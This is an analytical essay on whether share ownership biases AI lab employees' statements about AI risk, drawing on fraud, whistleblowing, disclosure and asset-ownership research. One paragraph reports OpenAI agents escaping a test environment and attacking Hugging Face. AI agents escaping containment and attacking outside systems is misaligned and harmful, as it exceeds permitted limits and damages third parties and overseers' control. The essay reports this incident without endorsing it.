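The people making these arguments have interests too. Start-ups of the kind Andreessen invests in would bear much of the cost of a licensing system. Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded, put $22 million into an AI start-up in July 2025, while he was advising the White House, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Sacks has said he and the firm had sold most of their AI holdings. On the other side, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic and said his firm had invested in it, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

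### What investors did after the call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. Share prices the following Monday roughly indicated who would gain or lose from a slowdown. Nvidia fell by more than 3 per cent and an index of chipmakers by almost 6 per cent, while Alphabet rose by almost 2 per cent, Microsoft by 1.6 and Meta by 1.4 (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Some software companies that investors had expected AI to disrupt rose by more than 3 per cent (Reuters, *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers*, 2026).

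Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg by saying that if progress slowed, the companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and profit from those they already had. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and others would use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

By this measure, a Google researcher who asked for a slowdown that weekend was supporting a policy that would make her slightly richer. If she owned $2 million of Alphabet stock, a 2 per cent rise would add $40,000 to its value. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, and he had a great deal of Nvidia stock to protect.

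One morning of trading is weak evidence. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising, and Luria doubted that the labs would slow down. General bad news would explain why the market fell, but it doesn't easily explain why Alphabet rose while its chip suppliers fell.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a listed share price that day. Shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which was disappointing for SoftBank whatever happened to AI research. Luria's explanation fits Anthropic less well than Alphabet, because Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on computing over a decade and cannot simply stop. Its employees would probably lose from a real slowdown, unless it hurt their competitors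 much more.

### Why a statement against interest shows sincerity better than truth

A *statement against interest* is a claim that would cost the speaker money if people acted on it. Listeners trust such claims more because the speaker has no obvious selfish reason to make them. American courts apply the same idea when a witness is unavailable. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may then admit a statement so damaging to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

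Suppose an employee with $2 million in shares says there is a one in three chance that AI will escape human control, and asks the government to halt her lab's work. Her shares make it unlikely that she is pretending. But they don't show how she arrived at one in three, and she could be sincere and still badly wrong about the future.

Sincerity counts for more when the speaker has seen what she describes. If the same employee says that her lab skipped a safety test last month, she can hardly be mistaken, so a listener convinced of her honesty should mostly believe her. Courts make a similar distinction when they admit a second-hand statement but still require the original speaker to have first-hand knowledge. Todor Markov's accusation that Altman lied to staff was partly about events Markov had lived through, so the money he stood to lose supports it better than it would support a forecast.

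Some statements only appear to go against the speaker's interest:

- Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, but the only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was admit outside evaluators, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out. If every competitor slows too, Anthropic keeps its place.
- Altman said that safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, OpenAI had already let it be known that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.
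- Anthropic filled 80 of the 261 pages of its prospectus with risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that disclosures approved by the SEC limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

None of these examples proves insincerity. A person who feared a race would also ask for everyone to slow down together, because a lab that slowed alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the speakers gave up less than it seemed, so their statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation that forfeits shares.

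### Motives other than equity

For most employees, the job matters more than the effect of their words on the share price. Suppose a researcher's chance of dismissal rises by five percentage points if she criticises her employer, and dismissal would cost her $400,000 in lost pay. Her expected cost is $20,000, five times what the letter-signer lost through her shares. A researcher who owns no equity faces the same expected cost.

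Colleagues can push people toward either reassurance or alarm. At a company where everyone is confident, a pessimist may keep quiet to get along. At Anthropic, where concern about safety is part of the culture, sounding worried may help someone fit in. thezvi suspected that some job candidates praise the company's responsible practices because they want to be hired.

Critics also have careers and reputations at stake, and raising an alarm can bring them attention. Coxon's posts about resigning after four months in a job had 165 million views, Townhall wrote, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to create an agency to police AI. Andreessen's 2023 essay extended the bootlegger label to people whom universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay to warn about AI. His point is fair, because a campaigner who concluded that the danger was small might lose her salary, but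 it applies equally to the staff of groups that AI investors fund to oppose regulation.

Funding can also link critics to the companies they criticise. Townhall reported that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon himself had received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Townhall took this as a sign that Anthropic's owners were paying for the campaign to regulate it. The links may be real, but many groups in this movement want to halt the work that makes Anthropic valuable. Funding them would be a strange choice for donors who wanted only to raise the value of their shares. Tallinn and Moskovitz could have invested in Anthropic and funded its critics out of the same concern about AI.

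Evaluators can depend on a lab financially without owning shares in it. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. At $200 million a year, Accenture has far more reason to keep its client happy than a researcher with $2 million in shares has. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine noted that it has received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic.

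Fear is also a motive. Infobae mentioned a safety leader at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. A person who believes that has far more at stake than her shares, which would be worthless to her if it happened. She may still be wrong, but no plausible amount of equity would make it profitable for her to give a warning she knew was false.

### Do the warnings and pauses of 2026 fit either theory?

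If equity mainly makes people reassuring, staff would sound calmer than outsiders who know the same facts, and would become more outspoken after leaving or selling their shares. Their companies would stop work only when forced to, and would resist laws that bind them. If equity mainly makes people alarmist, warnings would be more frequent when companies are raising money, and would focus more on how powerful the technology will be than on faults in current products. The proposed remedies would burden competitors more than the speaker's own company.

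OpenAI's summer pause is weak evidence for either theory. In July about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused some of its training and work on its next model, then resumed by mid-September. Sacks gave a plausible commercial explanation, writing that companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and that customers prefer predictable models, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). But a safety team acting purely out of concern would have asked for the same pause.

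Sacks's explanation also weakens his earlier charge against Anthropic. If slowing down is good business after an accident, a lab can recommend caution out of self-interest without exaggerating anything.

The timing and proposals of Amodei's September essay fit the alarm theory. He published it two months before Anthropic listed its shares, and most of his proposals depended on binding other companies. But publishing it would have been an odd risk for a founder trying to raise the listing price, since commentators immediately speculated that the underwriters would have to lower the valuation or postpone the sale.

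Anthropic's policies fit the reassurance theory better. In February it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Just before the listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic", which accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while retreating from its promises. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. If so, the company was seeking lighter rules for itself, which does not fit well with a plan to burden its rivals. It could still have wanted rules that were light for Anthropic and heavy for everyone else, so the details of its amendments matter.

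Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is the hardest case for both theories. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's stake is unknown, but Anthropic grants equity widely, and he said this while the company was preparing to sell shares. If his equity had made him reassuring, he would have defended his employer, and he would hardly have told investors that the lab known for safety had no plan if he had wanted to advertise it. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares and Hubinger probably had some, yet they agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether to stay.

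## What have studies found about shareholders' beliefs and willingness to report problems?

Hubinger and Coxon are only two people, too few to show how equity affects thousands of employees. Economists and accounting researchers have studied larger groups, mostly at ordinary companies. Some compared companies that gave staff more stock with companies that gave less. Others gave people assets at random and recorded what changed.

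No well-known study has matched lab employees' holdings with their statements on AI safety, and an outsider would struggle to do so without data on individual holdings. Writers on AI have sometimes treated the bias as obvious. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the developers' conflict of interest "unquestionable" and argues by analogy with tobacco and oil companies, which for years denied the harm their products did.

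### Option grants at companies that misreported

The best-known evidence on whether stock discourages employees from reporting problems comes from research on accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. They used shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2011 to find 784 cases at 663 companies, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). They compared these companies with all those in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation. ProMarket, an economics publication, reported on Call's presentation of the main averages at a conference in Toronto.

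| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees, as % of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49 |
| Accused companies, after it | 1.67 |
| Companies with no allegation | 1.62 |
| Accused companies where no whistleblower appeared | 2.44 |
| Accused companies where one did | 1.37 |

The proposed explanation is that misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain while it lasts and lose when someone exposes it. Managers who know this can grant options to give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Cydney Posner (2016), writing on a law firm's blog, reported from the paper that employees held options over 6.14 per cent of the company's shares in total where no whistleblower appeared, compared with 3.47 per cent where one did.

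The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the accused companies were already granting more options than the others before the misreporting began. If the other companies' average held steady, nearly two thirds of the gap during the misreporting (0.55 of 0.87 percentage points) already existed before it. The whistleblower figures also cannot cover exactly the same cases as the overall average of 2.49 per cent, since both groups' averages (2.44 and 1.37 per cent) are below it.

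That comparison depends on a small group, because whistleblowers targeted only about 10 per cent of the companies, according to Morris (2017) in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*. It also leaves out any company that avoided lawsuits by buying silence. Morris wrote that the accused companies issued 14 per cent more options than companies not accused of wrongdoing, but that figure matches the accused companies' own rise from 2.17 to 2.49. The gap between them and the other companies was about 54 per cent.

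The accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence from Call and his co-authors "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". They had used the word "circumstantial" themselves and acknowledged that they could not observe why any employee spoke up or stayed quiet.

Sloan offered two other explanations. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options because it can't afford higher salaries, and the same shortage may tempt its managers to falsify results. Alternatively, managers who have inflated the share price may grant options because overpriced stock is a cheap way to pay people. In either case, option grants and misreporting would rise together even if no one were trying to buy silence.

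The sums involved are another reason for doubt. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 5,000 ordinary employees. If they hold options over 6.14 per cent of the shares, the average employee's options cover $12,280 of stock. At 3.47 per cent, they cover $6,940. A scandal that cut the share price by 30 per cent would cost the average employee at most $3,684 in the first case and $2,082 in the second. It's hard to believe that a difference of about $1,600 decides whether someone reports a fraud when they could lose their job for reporting it. But some employees have far more at stake than the average, and they may be the ones who know about the fraud.

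If such small sums keep people quiet, the shareholdings at AI labs are a concern, because a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $600,000 in the same 30 per cent fall. If Sloan is right and the correlation has another cause, the study provides little evidence about labs.

### Does broad ownership make companies less honest?

Later studies looked at companies in general, not only those accused of fraud. They measured *earnings management* (using accounting judgements or business decisions to make profits look different from what they are).

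Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, analysed 9,508 company-years between 2004 and 2016. They found that companies whose ordinary employees held more options managed their reported earnings more, mostly through real business decisions such as selling on very easy credit or overproducing goods to lower the recorded cost of each one. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker where the board was more independent.

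Holderness and colleagues also tested Sloan's two explanations and found that neither accounted for their result. This only partly answers Sloan, because they studied earnings manipulation, not whistleblowing. They also could not tell whether employees or executives manipulated the earnings.

Birkhead (2024), in *Keeping them honest?*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared S&P 1500 companies from 2008 to 2019 and found that managers manipulated earnings less where employees broadly owned stock. He attributes this to employee-owners watching one another and sharing financial information more widely, which leaves managers less room to mislead outsiders.

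These results may both be right, since Birkhead studied a different kind of ownership. In the earlier research he cites, the average holding was about $27,000 for employees and $2.2 million for managers, and many employee-owners could not sell until they retired or left. He argued that holdings as small as the employees' offer little reward for manipulation. An AI researcher with $2 million in shares is more like the managers than the employees, so his reassuring result is a poor guide to her behavior.

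Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, used confidential data on the pay plans of individual accounting employees, who help prepare their companies' financial reports. Companies that paid these employees relatively well tended to publish better reports, but reports tended to be worse where the pay depended on results instead of being fixed. Both patterns were stronger where top executives also had more to gain from misreporting.

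This is the research on companies that comes closest to the position of a lab's safety evaluators. An accountant who closes the books and an evaluator who writes up a dangerous-capability test both make judgements that others rely on, and both may be paid more if those judgements are favourable. But Armstrong and colleagues did not assign the pay plans at random, and companies that tie their accountants' pay to results may differ in other ways, such as how hard they push everyone to meet targets.

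### Experiments on stock pay and reporting

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment that assigned managers different kinds of pay and tested their willingness to report wrongdoing. When a large reward for reporting was available, managers with restricted stock, which can't be sold until certain conditions are met, were more likely to report than managers with stock they could sell freely. Without a large reward, restricted stock could make managers less likely to report.

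Most lab employees hold some unvested equity, which restricts them in a similar way. The SEC pays large rewards for reports of securities fraud, but someone who warns that a model is dangerous generally can't expect one. The reward proposed in New York City would apply only where a company had broken the law. So the usual situation at a lab resembles the condition in which Rose and colleagues found that restricted stock could discourage reporting. Even at the SEC, Call told the Toronto conference, only 0.2 per cent of tips had led to a reward.

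Scheetz, Wall and Wilson ran an experiment on 211 people who had received stock options at work. They describe it in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft they marked as under substantial revision. Participants read about a manager who discovers that a colleague keeps recording expenses as assets, which inflates profits. Options make up about 80 per cent of the manager's yearly pay. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the colleague on the company's anonymous hotline.

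The experimenters varied whether a quarter of the options vested the next day or in four years, and whether the options were worth anything at the current share price. Participants with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, averaging 6.04, although a simple theory of self-interest predicts that they would report least. Those with worthless options and a long wait averaged 5.80, and the two other groups averaged about 5.4 or 5.5, if the groups were of similar size. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the damage to their company before it grows.

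The researchers also asked a control group of 216 salaried employees, who averaged 5.85 against 5.69 for the option holders. Chance could easily produce that difference. The researchers read the result as support for Sloan and describe the controls as having no experience of stock pay. But 57 per cent of the controls had held options at some point, so the comparison can't show much about people who have never had stock pay.

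Of the option holders whose options vested the next day, 65 per cent said they would sell if they discovered the fraud, and 85 per cent said they knew this was insider trading. Anthropic requires most staff to fix their sales in advance, which would prevent many employees from doing this.

These answers all concern a hypothetical case, and people are more willing to report problems on a questionnaire than at work. The hotline also belonged to the company, so reporting to it was a way to fix the problem quietly. A shareholder can have equally good reasons to tell her managers about a fault and to keep it from the public. If that holds at AI labs, equity might discourage public warnings while doing little to reduce internal ones, though nobody has tested this.

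Shareholders are usually the eventual victims of accounting fraud, whereas an unsafe AI system would also hurt people who own no part of the company. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment about law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. Financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report it and did not substantially weaken their other motives. Since money affected reporting even when the harm fell on outsiders, it seems reasonable to expect that a financial incentive to stay silent would matter too.

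In a 2013 study, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young examined a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees and found that moral concerns mattered more than personal benefit in decisions to report wrongdoing, as ProMarket noted. Federal employees own no shares in their agencies, so the survey can't show how a large stake would affect those concerns.

### Do shares change what their owners believe?

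Owning shares may also change what an employee sincerely believes. Comparing shareholders with other people can't show whether it does, because people who buy shares already differ from people who don't. They may be richer or more optimistic about business. If shareholders' opinions differ from other people's, the shares may have caused the difference, or the opinions may have led them to buy.

Researchers can solve this problem by drawing lots to decide who gets shares, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the shares.

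Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They assigned 1,036 of them to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100 and left 309 as controls. Most of the assets followed the prices of Israeli or Palestinian companies and indices, and a handful followed other countries in the region. For up to seven weeks, recipients could buy or sell a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers gave them no political message and asked about politics in separate surveys. When later asked what the study was about, only one participant mentioned the election.

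| Vote in 2015 | Control group | People assigned assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties, which favoured peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them | 35.8% | 31.2% |

Two years earlier the two groups had voted almost identically. Adjusting for past votes, income, religion and other characteristics barely changed the estimates, which were 6 points more for the left and 4.4 points fewer for the right. The evidence for the right's loss is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the assets had no effect. Both estimates are conservative because they count everyone assigned assets, including the roughly one-fifth who never took them up.

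The recipients came to favour the policy that usually raises share prices in the region. They did not do this for the money, since Jha and Shayo took the assets back from a third of them the weekend before the vote, and the effect on that group was at least as strong. The potential gains were also tiny. If a left-wing victory would raise the value of a voter's $100 by 10 per cent, and her ballot had a one in a million chance of deciding the election, her expected gain from voting left was a thousandth of a cent.

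The earlier calculation from stake, price change and chance would have predicted almost no effect in the Israeli experiment, as it did for a researcher who signs an open letter. The Israeli result suggests that her shares could still change her opinions, perhaps because she follows the company's news and thinks more often about what would raise or lower its value. Selling the shares might not undo this, since the effect on voting intentions in Israel lasted at least a year after the experiment.

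Two changes seem to explain about 30 per cent of the assets' effect on support for peace initiatives. People given assets became somewhat more likely to put economic issues above security, and they expected more economic benefit from a peace agreement. Jha and Shayo call this part of their analysis exploratory.

Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo ran a related trial on a national sample in England, published in 2021. People who invested in shares over six weeks moved to the right on questions such as merit, personal responsibility and equality. In Israel, where the main political divide was over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, owning assets moved votes to the left. Owning assets evidently doesn't push people in a fixed political direction, and what owners come to believe depends on what they learn to connect with the price of their assets.

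Another study, by Paolina Medina, Vrinda Mittal and Michaela Pagel, followed customers of an app that rewarded them with shares in shops they used. Customers spent more at those shops once they owned shares in them. This change in loyalty to one company is closer to an employee's position than a change in votes, but buying more from a company is very different from overlooking a fault in its product.

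### What surveys of AI researchers can and can't show

The most often quoted estimate of the danger from AI comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. These figures cover researchers at both companies and universities rather than AI lab employees specifically.

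Scholars at University College London later asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government an open question about what worried them most, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The answer in its headline is "our survey suggests not". A survey that broad could in principle compare company researchers with academics, but a difference between the two groups would not show the effect of equity.

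Selection effects alone could make equity seem to change people's estimates of AI risk. Suppose 1,000 researchers choose between labs and universities, and owning shares never changes anyone's mind. Of these, 300 think the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent and 700 think it is 5 per cent. If 100 of the more worried researchers and 400 of the less worried ones join labs, the average estimate is 10 per cent at the labs and 15 per cent at the universities. Anyone who saw only the averages might conclude that equity lowers people's estimates. If 200 of the more worried researchers and 300 of the less worried ones joined labs instead, the averages would swap, and equity would seem to raise people's estimates.

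Real gaps from selection can be much larger than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the 2023 question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the researchers' 5 per cent. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to small changes in the question and rapid progress in AI between the surveys. It does not list equity as an explanation.

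The groups may also differ in how much they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Lab employees who work on safety know its arguments well, so they might sound more worried than a typical professor even if their shares gave them a reason to play down the risk. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which could explain the survey result.

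The results also depend on who responds. The 2023 survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential-risk view for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the answers overstate how worried the field is.

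Academics can have financial interests too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) counted computer science professors, including some who write about AI ethics, who had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A professor who depends on a company's grant has a reason not to offend the company. Comparing industry with academia may therefore compare two kinds of financial interest instead of showing whether owning shares makes a difference.

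### How much of this applies to AI labs?

The fraud studies are most relevant to an employee who knows one damaging fact, such as that her lab skipped a test it claims to have run. Her choice is much like that of an accountant who finds false invoices. The main difference is how much money she has at risk, and the fraud studies offer little help with that because the average employee at the companies studied had a few thousand dollars at risk.

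Exposing misreporting is a poor comparison for general warnings about the future, because misreporting breaks a known rule and investigators can later establish whether it happened. Nobody can yet check an estimate that AI has a one in three chance of escaping control, or tell whether a wrong estimate is biased or an honest mistake. An employee who exposes fraud also knows that the share price will probably fall, whereas a frightening forecast might raise it.

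The randomised trials studied beliefs about an uncertain future, which is closer to the subject of most public statements on AI. But the assets were worth roughly a day of an average Israeli's pay, and recipients held them for weeks. A lab researcher may own several years' pay in one company and watch its price for most of a decade. In Israel, $50 had almost as much effect as $100, which suggests that the first few dollars produced most of the effect by directing recipients' attention. The trial could not show how much more effect $2 million would have, and a holding that large also gives its owner an ordinary financial motive.

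The direction of the bias is even harder to infer for lab shareholders. Jha and Shayo chose broad indices, banks and telephone companies, and avoided companies with obvious ties to the conflict. They expected a weaker effect on support for peace if people received large stakes in companies that profit from war. In their study, people learned to fear what threatened their assets. The work that makes a lab's shares valuable might also cause a catastrophe, so their owner could become more alert to the danger, or more attached to the idea that the lab can manage it.

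The evidence is strongest for employees who produce judgements that outsiders rely on, because the study of accountants and the calculations of incentives both suggest that reports get worse when pay depends on good news. The trials make it plausible that owning shares changes the opinions people express in essays, letters and forecasts, but they don't show in which direction. They also don't support the assumption that a small stake can't affect someone.

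### What study would settle the question?

A lab could randomly choose which new safety staff receive shares and which receive an equal value of cash. Everyone would do the same work for the same employer, so the comparison would separate the effect of owning shares from the effects of working there. Outside researchers would record each person's opinions before the random assignment and include people who turned down the job or later resigned in the results, since excluding them would bring back the selection effect.

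Asking only for forecasts would show whether owning shares changes people's opinions, but not whose opinions are better. The researchers could also give everyone the same files of model tests, some with planted faults, and count how many faults each group flagged. They would know the right answers because they had planted the faults themselves.

The required sample size is achievable. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is to divide the standard deviation of people's answers by the difference one hopes to detect, square the result, and multiply by 16. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × 5² = 400 people per group. Measuring opinions before the draw could cut this to about 200, if people's earlier and later answers are closely correlated. Anthropic added more than 4,000 employees in 21 months, although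 only some of them work on safety. The cash group would also have to promise not to buy the company's shares, which are now available to anyone.

A cheaper experiment became possible when Anthropic went public. Researchers could repeat the Israeli design with university scientists, giving half of them $500 of Anthropic stock and the other half $500 of a general index fund, then compare the two groups' forecasts and ratings of the lab's safety reports. The assets would cost $400,000 for 800 scientists. This would test the effects of attention and loyalty, but $500 is far too little to test the effect of substantial wealth.

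Past changes in Anthropic's share price might help researchers test whether owning more shares affects employees' willingness to speak out. The company's valuation roughly doubled between September 2025 and February 2026. If Anthropic sets grants in dollars, someone who joined shortly before an increase received about twice as many shares as someone who joined shortly after it, partly by luck. A researcher could compare how many people in each group signed the Pacing the Frontier letter in July 2026, using the joining dates that many employees list on LinkedIn. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed. Detecting a difference between signing rates of 10 and 15 per cent would require nearly 700 people in each group, or more than three months of hiring on each side of the increase at the company's average pace. Over periods that long, the groups might differ for other reasons, such as the news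 coverage of Anthropic when they applied.

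## Can the conflict be reduced by disclosure, cash pay, donation or sale?

A lab employee can tell the audience about a stake or make the stake smaller. Disclosure is the usual choice, and *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found that virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest includes it. It requires little regulation and costs less than more thorough remedies, according to EASE's *Consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (2012). Reducing the stake usually costs the employee more, because she gives up shares whose price may rise.

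### What should a disclosure contain?

Four facts would tell an audience most of what it needs:

- Which labs the speaker owns shares in. Coxon's entry on the Pacing the Frontier letter named Anthropic, but his shares were in OpenAI.
- Whether the shares have vested, and so whether she would keep them if she resigned.
- Roughly what fraction of her wealth they make up.
- Whether and when she plans to sell. Next month's share price matters a great deal to someone who is about to sell and much less to someone who will hold for ten years.

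A researcher could disclose her vested shares, unvested shares, holdings in other labs and plans to sell in two sentences: "About half my savings are in vested Anthropic shares, I would lose a similar amount in unvested shares if I left, and I own nothing in other labs. I plan to sell a third of the vested shares next year." That reveals less about her finances than a dollar figure would. Markov gave the fraction of his savings, Ho gave a dollar amount and Coxon named his companies, but none of them is known to have covered all four points.

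### Does disclosure help listeners?

The best-known experiments on disclosure used jars of coins. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers examined a jar closely and then advised people who had seen it only briefly and from a distance. These people earned more for guessing the jar's value accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was high. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24.

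Listeners who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the increase in advisers' exaggeration after disclosure. Cain and colleagues offered two reasons for this increase. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel that warning them makes it morally acceptable to pursue her own interest.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found a partial remedy in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. People discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Anthropic did something similar when it released METR's review of its sabotage report together with its own team's review.

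In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. They wrote that even disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. Lab employees are more like doctors than like the advisers in those experiments, because most of them probably believe what they say about AI risk. A listener who senses this may not discount their claims at all.

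The coin-jar results don't transfer neatly to AI labs, though. The listeners knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high guess, but a reader who learns that a researcher owns $2 million of Anthropic stock doesn't know whether the stock has raised or lowered her estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so he can't correct for it. Don Moore, one of the experimenters, made a similar point about medicine in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. He thought that people struggle to interpret disclosures and that it is better to eliminate conflicts than merely to disclose them.

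The harm from disclosure is probably smaller at labs too. In the experiments, listeners without a disclosure had no particular reason to suspect their adviser, while readers of an essay by an Anthropic employee already tend to assume she owns shares. Disclosure would help most where that assumption is wrong, as it was for Coxon, or where readers wouldn't think to make it, as with a professor who used to work at a lab. No well-known experiment has tested whether lab staff exaggerate more after disclosing a stake.

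### Paying evaluators in cash

In September 2024 Adam Scholl proposed a more direct fix in the LessWrong post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He observed that nearly all lab staff receive much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if their employer stopped releasing models, so people whose job is to warn about unsafe models risk losing a lot of money by doing it. Scholl thought labs could avoid this by paying them in cash.

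A commenter who had made a similar suggestion gave the best objection he knew. If an evaluator owns as much equity as her colleagues, they can see that a warning from her would cost her money. They may also trust her more if she is an ordinary employee and not a member of a separate safety camp. A company might then be more willing to act on a verdict that hurts it.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as she can, and the company should then do what it has already promised to do at that level of risk. On this view, the company's risk management is broken if its response depends on how loyal she seems or what she gave up to give the warning. The first commenter agreed but did not expect labs to manage risk that well, and he thought it hard to specify the right responses in advance.

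They disagreed about where the process is more likely to fail. If evaluators would give the same verdict whatever they owned, but executives tend to ignore them, equity makes the verdicts more persuasive and does little harm. If executives would act on any clear warning, but evaluators tend to talk themselves out of giving one, equity does harm and has no benefit. The commenter who raised the objection still favoured cash. He thought equity would be fine if evaluators were incorruptible and entirely altruistic, but he was not confident that all of them were.

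A large lab could afford to replace employees' equity with cash without serious difficulty. One participant put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, with about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees would take roughly $600 million a year. But few of them evaluate risks. Replacing the equity of 50 evaluators paid $850,000 each would take about $28 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in every four hours at its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. Pay has probably risen since 2024, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

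Evaluators might end up with less money if their lab paid them in cash instead of equity. If the share price triples, a researcher with a $1.2 million share grant has $3.6 million, while a colleague who received the same amount in cash still has $1.2 million. Cash protects the colleague if the price halves, but people who join AI labs tend to expect growth. If a lab replaced evaluators' equity with cash of the same initial value, its best researchers might avoid the evaluation team.

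Cash pay would also miss part of the conflict:

- Someone who moves to the evaluation team from another job at the lab still owns the shares she earned there.
- The executives who receive her verdict and decide what to do about it own far more equity than she does.
- She could still lose her salary if her managers resented the verdict.
- Since Anthropic went public, an evaluator there could simply buy its shares with her cash unless her contract forbade it.

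The lab would also have to define who counts as a risk evaluator, which is difficult because engineers, managers and policy staff all contribute to a release decision. One participant wanted to go further and take equity away from all technical and policy staff, but doubted that the labs could afford it. The same person suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a large prize. Someone replied that this would exclude anyone without other income, and that people who work unpaid are often compensated in some way by someone else.

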